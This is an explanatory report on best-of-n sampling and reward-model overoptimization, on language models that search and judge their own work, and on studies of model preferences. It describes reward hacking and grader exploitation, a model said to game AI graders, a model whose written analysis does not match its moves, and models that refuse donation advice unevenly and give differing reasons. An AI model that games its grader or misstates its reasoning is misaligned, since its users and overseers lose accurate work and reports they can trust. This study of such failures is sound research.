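Best-of-n sampling joins a ranker to a language model with only a few lines of code. With no game tree or opponent, it is about the simplest composite system in everyday use. When the ranker makes mistakes, choosing from more answers can improve the result up to a point and then make it worse.

### The algorithm

1. The program draws n answers to a prompt from a language model, each independently of the others.
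2. A ranker gives each answer a score.
3. The program returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

The language model is the *generator*. The ranker may be a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer; a *verifier*, which judges whether an answer is correct; or the language model itself. The choice rule is to pick the highest-scoring answer. The generator and the choice rule together make up the optimizer, but it doesn't look ahead.

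### How strongly the program selects

Different rankers use different scales, so it helps to convert each score to a *quantile*, the share of the generator's answers that score no higher. If ties are rare, the quantile of a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile is below some level t only if all n answers are below t, which has probability tⁿ. The winner's average quantile is therefore

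1 − ∫₀¹ tⁿ dt = n / (n + 1).

With four answers, the winner is on average at quantile 0.80, and with 16 it is at 0.94. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that n/(n + 1) is also the highest possible *win rate*, the chance that the winner beats one fresh answer from the generator. This is because each of n + 1 random answers is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one beats the winner once in n + 1 times.

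Researchers also measure how far selection moves the output away from what the generator would have written, usually with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. To calculate it, one divides the probability that best-of-n returns an answer by the probability that the generator writes it, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the result over the answers that best-of-n returns. The divergence, measured in *nats*, is zero if selection changes nothing and grows as the returned answers become less typical of the generator. It is also the average amount of evidence the text would give a reader trying to tell whether an answer came from best-of-n or straight from the generator.

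The quantiles make it easy to calculate. The winner's quantile u has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, while a random answer's has density 1, so the logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, which gives

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Answers drawn (n) | Winner's average quantile | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
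| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 |
| 60,000 | 0.99998 | 10.00 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. After a few draws, best-of-n returns the good one almost every time, and extra draws barely change the result. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is close to exact when the generator is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as is usual with long texts.

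The generator also limits best-of-n, because the program can return an answer only if the generator wrote it in one of the n draws. Best-of-n therefore makes any particular answer at most n times as likely as a single draw would. If the generator would write a particular proof once in a million attempts, best-of-64 will return it at most 64 times in a million, however highly the ranker scores it.

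### Verifiers that make mistakes

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers to a hard question are right. With a perfect verifier, best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one of the n answers is right, which has probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With 50 answers that is 92%.

Now suppose the verifier passes every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones, and the program picks at random among the answers that pass. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 right ones and 19 wrong ones pass, so the pick is right about 72% of the time. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that something passes but doesn't raise the share of passing answers that are right, so accuracy can't rise above about 72% however large n is.

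A third verifier makes far fewer mistakes. It misjudges only 1 answer in 1,000, but that answer is wrong and gets a higher score than every right one. The program succeeds only if its n samples include at least one right answer and no misjudged ones, which has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.949ⁿ.

| Answers drawn | Perfect verifier | Passes 2% of wrong answers | Scores 1 answer in 1,000 far too high |
|---|---|---|---|
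| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | 70% | 88% |
| 100 | 99% | 72% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 72% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 72% | 1% |

The third verifier does best at about 77 answers, where the program is right 91% of the time. After that, each extra draw is more likely to add a deceptive answer than to supply a missing right one. By 1,000 answers, this verifier does much worse than the second, even though the second makes 19 times as many mistakes. Under heavy selection, the result depends on how often the ranker is wrong about the answers it scores highest, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

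### Overoptimization in experiments

OpenAI researchers found a curve of this kind in an early test of verifiers, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). They collected 8,500 school maths problems and trained a generator on them. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second network, the verifier, to predict these labels. On new problems, the program drew 100 solutions from the generator and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This method, with 6 billion parameters in each network, slightly outperformed single answers from a model with 175 billion. Today's models solve such problems easily, but the method is still in use.

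Cobbe and colleagues found that results improved as they sampled up to 400 solutions, then started to decline. They suggest that a larger search is more likely to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Their labels probably contributed, because they counted a solution as correct if it reached the right number, even by bad reasoning. Taking a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions worked better than choosing the one with the highest score. The vote worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200.

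Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline in more detail. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. They selected answers by proxy score and scored those answers with the gold model. As n increased, the gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

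For best-of-n, the gain in gold score over the generator's average closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the divergence. The constant α reflects how fast selection helps at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors catch up. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the divergence. Since divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, this takes a great many answers. If the gain peaked at n = 64, for example, it would not vanish until n reached nearly 900,000. Beyond that point, selected answers would be worse on average than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

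Gold scores were higher and declined less when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's.

Random noise in the scores is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then part of every increase in score is real. The real share is

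Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If quality and the proxy's error have equal variances, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality, so quality never goes down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall in quality to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. My third verifier's deceptive answers would be an extreme case of the same problem.

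The experiment leaves out errors that arise when human ratings differ from what people really want. The gold model was trained only to imitate those ratings, so a real system could go wrong in ways that this set-up cannot detect.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the range in which a higher proxy score means strictly lower true quality. It notes that researchers have found the same pattern, with true quality rising and then falling, even in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model.

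### Selecting less strictly

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how to stop sampling before true quality starts to fall. They compare best-of-n to an auction in which the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, as n increases, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once, so if it has peaked and started to fall, drawing more answers won't raise it again. They call this pattern of hacking inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to keep improving, so whether it falls depends on the ranker.

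One remedy is to choose n carefully. Another is to change the choice rule. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a version in which the program picks among the n answers at random, with probabilities that favour high scores:

P(answer i) = e^(β·sᵢ) / Σ e^(β·sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of answer i, and β sets how strongly the selection favors high scores (it is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' formula). If three answers score 1, 2 and 3 and β is 1, the program picks them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. When β is zero, the program ignores the scores, and as β grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed β, drawing more answers brings the output closer to the best possible compromise between a high average score and a small divergence from the generator. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

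Khalaf and colleagues tested these remedies with small reward models trained on labels from a larger one. In some runs they added errors to a quarter of the labels. Each reward model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where quality rose and then fell as n grew, choosing the right n gave peak quality. The softened rule with a well-chosen β also reached the peak, and quality did not then fall. Where the ranker's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting ignored them. In a more artificial test, the ranker was wrong only about the 5% of answers it ranked highest, and the softened rule still scored about 10% higher than strict selection once n reached roughly 50.

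Their method for finding the right setting needs true scores for a sample of answers, which may be expensive. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, find that softening helps most when the ranker is poor. With a perfect ranker, softening would only throw away good answers. In the example above, it makes the program pass over the best answer a third of the time.

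### Exchanging the parts

Best-of-n gives unusually clean results when someone changes one part and keeps the others.

If n is 1, the only answer is selected whatever its score. The ranker still runs, and its order is as complete and transitive as before, but it doesn't affect the output. The ranker also has no effect on the output for any n if β is zero.

If the program takes the lowest score instead of the highest, it returns the worst of the n answers, with an average quantile of 1/(n + 1). As Aminian and colleagues point out, the softened rule approaches worst-of-n when β is a large negative number, so changing β can move the rule from favoring the worst answer, through indifference, to favoring the best. Negating the ranker's scores and still taking the highest also returns the worst answer. Taking the lowest score and negating the scores have different effects in minimax, which also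 uses the scores to predict the opponent's moves, but best-of-n uses them only to choose an answer. The second step of the argument, that the same scores can serve opposite ends, therefore holds here without the qualifications that chess required.

The difference between game search and best-of-n is even clearer when scores are random. Beal and Smith's program searched over random numbers and still favoured mobility. If best-of-n scores answers at random, each answer is equally likely to be chosen, so the single round of selection adds no tendency of its own and the output is an ordinary sample from the generator.

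The generator, however, has strong tendencies. If it typed 100 letters at random instead, it would almost never produce meaningful text. Best-of-64 can make any such text at most 64 times as likely, so it would still almost always return gibberish. A selected answer is fluent and relevant almost entirely because the generator learned to write that way from human writing and from training to be helpful. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected the verifier relied on fairly crude cues.

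The ranker determines which way the output shifts, n and β determine how far, and the generator determines where it starts. When n is small, the starting point matters most, so reading a few of the generator's answers would show more about what the system tends to do than studying the reward model would.

### High scores and good answers

Best-of-n returns high-scoring answers, which are not always the good answers its users want. Suppose a reward model favours long answers and a user needs a short one. The program will keep returning long answers because nothing in it detects that they have failed the user. If it can be said to aim at anything, it aims at the score. Its developers care about quality, so when they notice the problem they retrain the reward model or lower n, much as Shannon would have added a minus sign when the tournament rules changed.

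The program pursues high scores only in a very limited way, though. It can't tamper with the ranker or write an answer designed to exploit its errors. In the simplest set-up, the generator has no information about the ranker, and the wrong solutions that Cobbe and colleagues' verifier scored highly arose by chance during sampling.

Some AI safety researchers worry about systems without this limitation. They object to any design in which one part, the actor, proposes plans, another part, the grader, evaluates them, and the actor's main aim is to get a high grade. Their argument runs as follows:

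1. Any grader that people can build will give some plans much higher grades than they deserve.
2. An actor that cares only about the grade has as much reason to look for those plans as for good ones.
3. The more plans it can consider, and the better it understands the grader, the more likely it is to find them.
4. A sufficiently capable actor will therefore exploit the grader's errors instead of doing what its designers wanted.

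They illustrate this with two schoolboys. One wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, and the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As the first boy gets cleverer, he finds ways to impress his mother without working, and eventually he does little else. The second boy could also find these tricks, but they wouldn't help him work hard.

On this view, even a grader for planting flowers would have exploitable errors if the actor could choose among enough plans, so the problem doesn't come from the complexity of human values. The design is also wasteful, because the actor searches for plans that exploit the grader's errors while the grader has to guard against them.

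The researchers who make this argument don't object to using grades in training, or to thinking of a few plans and choosing the one that seems best. Best-of-4 sampling is much like choosing among a few plans. Best-of-60,000 with a weak proxy resembles the actor more closely, because it reliably finds the proxy's errors even though no part of it searches for them.

Critics reply that the second boy's mother had to instil his values, using her own judgement of when he was working hard. If she praised him in the wrong cases, he might have come to value something slightly different, such as taking harder and harder courses until he failed them all. An AI system that pursues a slightly wrong value with great skill could do as much damage as one that exploits a grader. The conflict between what designers want and what the system selects for arises in both designs, because both require designers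 to specify values somehow. Critics also say that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that this particular actor can't exploit it.

Defenders of the argument reply that designers may build the wrong grader, and that using a grader adds a second problem because the actor may exploit whatever they built. They also think that small flaws in a value usually do little harm, since a system that values diamonds has no reason to seek out things that merely look like diamonds to it. The critics object that if training accidentally produced a system that values pictures of diamonds, it would put all of its planning into making pictures.

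I think the critics are right that the two designs need a fair comparison, and nobody in the exchange offers a way to measure which error would be larger. The best-of-n experiments support the third step of the argument, at least for fixed and flawed rankers, because considering more options made the results worse even with no actor trying to cheat. They also suggest a compromise that some participants favour. A system can draw its plans from a generator of sensible plans and give only moderate preference to those with high grades, as softened best-of-n does. The drawback is that its plans will never differ much from what the generator would have produced.

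### One round of selection

Best-of-n and tree search both generate options and use scores to choose among them, but a tree search such as AlphaZero's also uses the scores from early simulations to decide where later ones go. In best-of-n, the 64th answer comes from the same distribution whatever the first 63 scored. Tree search also applies the rules of the game to find out what could happen after each move, while best-of-n has no comparable way to work out what will happen after a user reads an answer.

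Best-of-n can choose only from the answers it samples, whereas a chess program lists every legal move. If each sample has a 5% chance of being right, there is about an 8% chance that all 50 samples are wrong, and then even a perfect verifier can't select a right answer.

Among the chess programs, best-of-n sampling is most like the one-ply player, which also scores each option once. That player was goal-directed only in the weak sense that its choices responded to one immediate effect of its moves. Whether best-of-n is goal-directed even in this sense depends on the ranker. If the answers are computer programs and the verifier runs each one on a set of tests, the selection depends on what the programs do. A reward model predicts one effect of an answer, the rating that a person would give it. A ranker that counted words would predict no effects, so best-of-n with that ranker would not be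 goal-directed even in the weak sense.

For a single question, best-of-n is mostly selection. It improves one outcome and does not follow up if the answer turns out badly. It becomes more like an agent if a program uses it repeatedly during a task, with a ranker that predicts the task's final result. Each step is then like a move by AlphaZero's value-only player.

Some versions of best-of-n select part of an answer at a time. Suppose an answer has ten parts and each is good half the time, independently of the rest. Drawing whole answers until one has all ten parts good takes 1,024 attempts on average, while redrawing each part until it is good takes about 20 parts in total. Real answers don't divide so neatly, but Beirami and colleagues report that selecting block by block can match ordinary best-of-n with about a tenth as many samples. The method needs a ranker that can judge unfinished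 answers. Cobbe and colleagues had trained a verifier that predicted, after every word or word fragment, whether the solution would turn out to be correct. A value network makes the same kind of prediction, but they used the verifier only to rank finished solutions.

Developers can also train the generator on the answers that best-of-n selects, as Meta did with its Llama 2 models. After enough training, the generator tends to write high-scoring answers at the first attempt, much as Leela's policy network learned to pick moves that a search would have chosen. The developers can then remove the ranker and draw a single answer, but the output will still lean towards the kinds of answers the ranker scored highly, including those it scored too highly by mistake.

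## Language models that both score and search

Best-of-n sampling usually uses two networks, one to write the answers and another to score them. A single language model can do both jobs, and it can also drop an unpromising idea and try another. The ranker and the optimizer then share parameters, so nobody can remove one and leave the other running. How much of the optimizer the model supplies depends on how people use it.

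### One puzzle, four arrangements

For example, in one number puzzle the player has to make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 12, using each number once and any of the four arithmetic operations. One solution is 12 ÷ (3 − 5 ÷ 2), which starts by dividing 5 by 2. Starting with 2 × 12 looks much more promising because it makes 24 at once, but the player can't then use the 3 and the 5 and still end with 24.

In *comparison only*, a researcher shows the model two half-finished attempts, one with 24, 3 and 5 left and one with 2.5, 3 and 12 left, and asks which is better. A good model picks the second. Like Shannon's evaluator, it has ranked two positions, but it has not solved the puzzle.

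In *outside search*, an ordinary program keeps a list of half-finished attempts. It has the model score each one, keeps the best few, extends them by a step and repeats. This puzzle has only 36 possible first steps and 3,888 complete sequences, so a program could try them all without scores. Larger problems have too many sequences to try them all, so the program uses the scores to choose which attempts to continue.

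In *written search*, the model receives only the puzzle. It writes that 2 × 12 makes 24 but leaves 3 and 5 unused, then goes back, tries 5 ÷ 2 and continues until it has an answer. Its proposals, judgements and decisions to backtrack all appear in one text.

In *compressed search*, the model writes the solution straight away, much as Leela's policy network picks a strong move without a tree search.

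| Arrangement | Who proposes steps | Who scores them | Who decides what to pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison only | The researcher | The model | Nobody |
| Outside search | The model or a program | The model or a program | A program |
| Written search | The model | The model | The model |
| Compressed search | No visible steps | No visible scores | The model |

### Search run by an outside program

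*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) introduced a well-known early version of outside search and tested it on puzzles of this kind. GPT-4 proposed the next steps and judged three times, for each unfinished attempt, how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. A short program kept the five best attempts at each stage. This method solved 74% of 100 hard puzzles, compared with 45% when the program kept only the best attempt at each stage and 4% when GPT-4 wrote out a single line of reasoning. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the program around it.

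By contrast, in AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to code, and the user's evaluator runs and scores each new version. An evolutionary procedure keeps high-scoring versions and puts some of them into later prompts so the models can build on them. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

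In AlphaEvolve, the language models are part of the optimizer, and the evaluator that ranks programs is ordinary code. A user who wanted slow programs could reverse the evaluator's scores and keep the same models. The models might keep proposing faster code for a while if the prompt still described the old goal, just as AlphaZero's policy would keep suggesting moves that used to win.

Outside search also works badly if the model's scores conflict. Some software agents ask a language model how much their user would pay for various items, fit a utility function to the answers and act on it. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one utility function can reproduce such answers. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $50 for a chair, it should also estimate that the person would pay $20 to exchange the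 lamp for the chair. The models' answers were so inconsistent that no single utility function could summarize them faithfully. An agent's purchases may therefore depend on which questions its programmer chose to ask.

### Search in the model's own reasoning

Written search became common after OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024. Developers train such models with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes whatever led to high rewards more likely. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned this way to re-examine its steps and start again, although the rewards depended mainly on whether the final answer was right.

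A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, as happened with Cobbe and colleagues' maths problems. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek therefore trained one model to grade proofs and used those grades to train another to write them. The second model also graded its own proofs, and it earned a higher reward for identifying a flaw than for wrongly grading the proof as correct. It could then revise a proof until it found nothing more to fix. With many attempts per problem, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics competition for undergraduates.

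Newer models also write descriptions of the world they are searching. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar environments as logical rules, in a shorthand of its own. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. The model can use these rules to predict what an action would lead to, as AlphaZero uses the rules of chess, but it had to work them out itself, whereas AlphaZero was given its rules by its programmers.

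Even when a model writes out its search, the surrounding software determines how much of that search is kept from one step to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when the software carried forward only the notes that the model chose to keep, and 99.9% when it also preserved the model's earlier reasoning between requests.

### What reinforcement learning does to written reasoning

The text a language model writes may not be the search itself. To test how well the text matches the model's choice, Dionisopoulos and colleagues taught chess to a small language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a chess engine. In one version, the examples gave a position and its best move. In another, they gave the best line of play for the next four to six plies and the resulting change in the engine's score.

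After reinforcement learning, both versions played well by the researchers' tests. The model that had learned from lines of play mostly chose moves that fitted what it had written, but the model that had learned from single moves often wrote an analysis and then played a good move that had little to do with it. The second model's moves still kept improving, and longer analyses don't explain the improvement. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it may have been rationalizing a move its internal calculations had already settled, which in this report's terms means doing compressed search and writing an imitation of written search.

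Another language model judged whether the reasoning and the move agreed, which measures consistency, not whether the reasoning caused the move. A stronger test would be to edit the analysis midway and check whether the move changes.

Reinforcement learning made good moves more common and bad ones rarer. It also reduced false statements about the board, although the rewards did not penalize them. Examples that described an alpha-beta search in words, with correct branches and values, did more harm than good when they were the main addition to the training data. Most of that text was stock phrases. After a little training, an even smaller model could predict 71% of it with near certainty, so the text taught little about chess, and a model can learn to imitate it without learning to search.

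The researchers also gave the model two tasks that differ only in the choice rule. Both show a position and five moves, but one asks for the best move and the other asks for the worst. Reversing the choice rule in Shannon's program required changing the code, but here it only requires changing one word in the prompt.

### One model as author and judge

A system in which one model both generates and judges could go wrong if, for example, the model relies on its first attempt or prefers its own output to better work by someone else.

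A language model that relies on its first attempt is in effect doing best-of-n sampling with n equal to 1, so its ability to tell a good draft from a bad one would not affect its output.

A model's preference for its own work would be a fault in the ranker. If the preference added the same bonus to everything the model wrote, it would not affect the choice between two of the model's own drafts, but it could make the model reject a better draft by someone else. It could also make the model stop too soon, perhaps after its first attempt, because a draft that already seems excellent gives no reason to write another.

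A model that judges its own answers can also repeat the mistakes it made when writing them. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and an independent judge accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 60 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 88% of accepted answers are right. Now suppose the model judges its own answers, and the misconceptions behind three-quarters of its errors also lead it to accept those errors. It still accepts the 60 right answers, but it also accepts those 30 errors and a fifth of the other 10, so only 65% of accepted answers are right. Drawing more answers would not help, because the model would keep producing errors that it accepts.

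Training can improve self-assessment, as DeepSeekMath-V2 shows, but mathematics has fairly clear standards of correctness. For most office work, the judge is another model or a person in a hurry. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, but it describes an actor that exploits its grader, which simple best-of-n sampling can't do. A model that grades itself may be especially well placed to do this, because the actor and the grader are the same model.

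### Consistent rankings and their critics

Outside search and written search use scores that serve the task, such as whether some numbers can reach 24. Language models also rank outcomes they have not been asked to pursue. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the rankings were more orderly in larger models, which chose more decisively, fit a utility function more closely and had fewer cycles in their preferences. A linear formula applied to a large model's internal activations could predict its choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

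The rankings also have more structure than a list of likes. In larger models, the utility of a gamble comes close to the average utility of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues also described 20 situations, each with two possible starting points and two possible endings. Larger models tended to value a starting point according to how likely it was to lead to the better ending, and this pattern disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic. The researchers interpret this as a sign of goal-directed planning, but AlphaZero's value network also rates a position by where it is likely to lead, without pursuing any goal on its own.

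Some of the values are disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference if asked directly.

Critics objected that models often favour whichever option comes first, and that a forced choice leaves no way to express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues had averaged each model's choices over both orders. Suppose a model picks a parrot over a bicycle every time the parrot comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second. The average is 60%, a weak preference for the parrot. A model that always picks the first option gets 50%, which counts as a tie. The researchers replied that always picking the first option is how some models express indifference, as a person might. This is reasonable for ties, but it doesn't show how much of a weak preference comes from the question's format.

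In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) also criticize two-option questions for mixing genuine preferences with other influences. They argue that how researchers ask affects the measured gap between what models endorse and what they choose. In another experiment, each model had to choose by writing a single *token*, the word or word fragment that language models produce at each step. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), such choices reflect quick associations rather than deliberate reasoning. A ranking measured this way might change if the model wrote out a page of search before choosing.

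The wording around a choice also affects what a model picks. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) had models choose between a premium product and a cheaper one. The average model was more than twice as likely to take the premium product if the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practicality. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one more than tripled the rate, and paying by gift card instead of from a checking account raised it by 36%. A model's ranking might be perfectly transitive under each wording and still differ between wordings, so a description of the ranking needs to include the prompt. People respond to similar cues and still have goals, so this sensitivity doesn't show that models have none.

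### Whether rankings predict behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and the researchers concluded that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. This is better evidence than a choice between two letters, because the model has to generate the options itself. But a model that names a painting is still answering a question about preferences, and it gives up nothing by doing so.

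In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute had five leading models compare every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and also rank 36 of them directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical orders. The researchers then measured three kinds of behaviour in separate conversations.

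The models' advice followed their rankings closely. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support, the correlation between the advice and the ranking was 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to distribute, it was 0.80 to 0.91.

All five models also refused more often to give donation advice about recipients they ranked low. Three of the models gave different reasons as well. When refusing advice about high-ranked recipients, they nearly always called the choice a personal decision, but for low-ranked ones they also appealed to neutrality fairly often. A user who saw only one refusal could not tell that it reflected a ranking.

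The quality of the models' work was barely related to how they ranked the recipients. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they ranked high, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear relationship. The largest effect was about 64 extra correct answers out of 9,427. On tasks that required several steps and software tools, the researchers found no effect, but they compared only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small one.

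Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training to be helpful may suppress preferences when a user needs help, in which case those preferences could reappear in less clear-cut situations. Or the rankings may be shallow associations from the training data that affect advice but not effort. The researchers kept written reasoning to a minimum, so their experiment provides little evidence about models that deliberate at length.

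Zhou and Ackerman found that models write no better for outcomes they rank high, and ruled out some other explanations for this. Quality did not depend on how much two outcomes differed in utility, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives had no effect. Letting the models reason before writing an essay didn't help. The models were able to write better, since texts written after a plain instruction to try harder easily beat the baseline, while texts written for high-ranked outcomes did no better than it. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved its work, which won 61.2% of comparisons.

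*do llms have desires*, a summary of the study with readers' comments, adds that telling models to try harder did not raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. Models apparently do their best on those tests by default, so a preference could have no visible effect there. One reader suggested that the models could tell that the sponsors were fictional. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change the models' work, and that the models seldom expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. In one partial exception, when the difference between two policies was very large, models seemed to write worse for the policy they ranked low, though no better for the one they ranked high.

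Games can test how a model acts on several aims at once. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), three models answered direct questions as if they valued their own payoff and their partner's about equally. Their choices in strategic games implied less concern for the partner and the environment than their answers had. The comparison is limited because different preferences can lead to the same move.

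A model's choices can also be less biased than its associations. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs in a word-association test but did not systematically favour men when selecting people for those jobs.

Researchers can instead start from the choices and work back to a ranking, but a choice reflects beliefs as well as values. A model may recommend treating a patient because it assigns the disease a high probability or because it treats a missed case as very bad. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask for the model's probabilities as well as its decisions, then work out how bad each kind of error would have to be to best explain the two together. If a model starts recommending treatment once the disease is 20% likely, for example, it is acting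 as if a missed case were four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because the expected harms are then equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). The ranking is chosen to fit these decisions, so a useful test is whether it also predicts new ones.

Even then, the reward may not be what the researchers intended. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) gave models coins for some actions to test whether payment could outweigh their preferences about content. It acknowledges that a model might simply have been collecting coins, though this is less likely because different models responded differently.

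### A language model finding its way through a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model while it pursued a goal, which none of the experiments above did. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The prompt showed a grid with walls and told the model to reach a goal square, moving one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15, and the researchers compared each move with the shortest route.

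The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than following a habit such as moving right. The model fits the working meaning of "goal-directed" because its moves changed when the goal or the walls did.

The model could also handle an intermediate goal: when a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in about two-thirds of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with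 progress during training, since keys usually mean progress in games. Training had apparently added a weak attraction to keys to the goal set by the prompt.

The researchers trained a second, small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. It labelled about 70% of squares correctly and located the model and the goal approximately. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal. However, some moves must have been optimal on the reconstructed grid by chance, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on an open grid.

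The activations also contained some information about later moves. Before the model wrote its reasoning, another small network could predict its next move 41.5% of the time and all five of its next moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, accuracy for the next move rose to 66.5%, while the reconstruction of the grid became less accurate. The model seems to use written reasoning to turn a general picture of the problem into a decision about its next move.

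It is still uncertain whether the model uses this picture. Copying in activations from a grid with the goal elsewhere changed the model's choices only when the researchers did it at every layer at once. They also didn't ask the model which of two squares it would rather be on. This would be easy to add and would show whether the ranking the model gives when asked matches the one its moves imply.

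### One prompt or one training run away

According to the fourth step of the argument, a consistent ranking is not a goal, because nothing uses it to decide what to do. This is less reassuring for a language model than for Shannon's evaluator, because very little may need to be added before the model's rankings guide decisions. Tree of Thoughts needed only a short program and some prompts to turn GPT-4's judgements into a search.

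But an added optimizer usually has its own objective. In Tree of Thoughts, the program prompted the model to judge whether the remaining numbers could reach 24. In the grid experiment, the goal was a square given in the prompt, and in the chess study, the engine's ratings determined the reward. None of these objectives would have depended on a ranking of human lives by country, however consistent it was. The evidence therefore doesn't support the fear that any search will optimize for the ranking found by forced choices.

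The ranking does affect the outcome when the task requires nearly the same comparison. Suppose a foundation is giving away $1 million in 1,000 grants, and for each grant a program asks a model which of two applicants to fund. Slama and colleagues' results suggest that the money would largely follow the model's existing ranking, including any unintended parts. This would take one prompt and no new training. If the same model instead wrote appeals for the applicants, Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that the ranking would make little difference.

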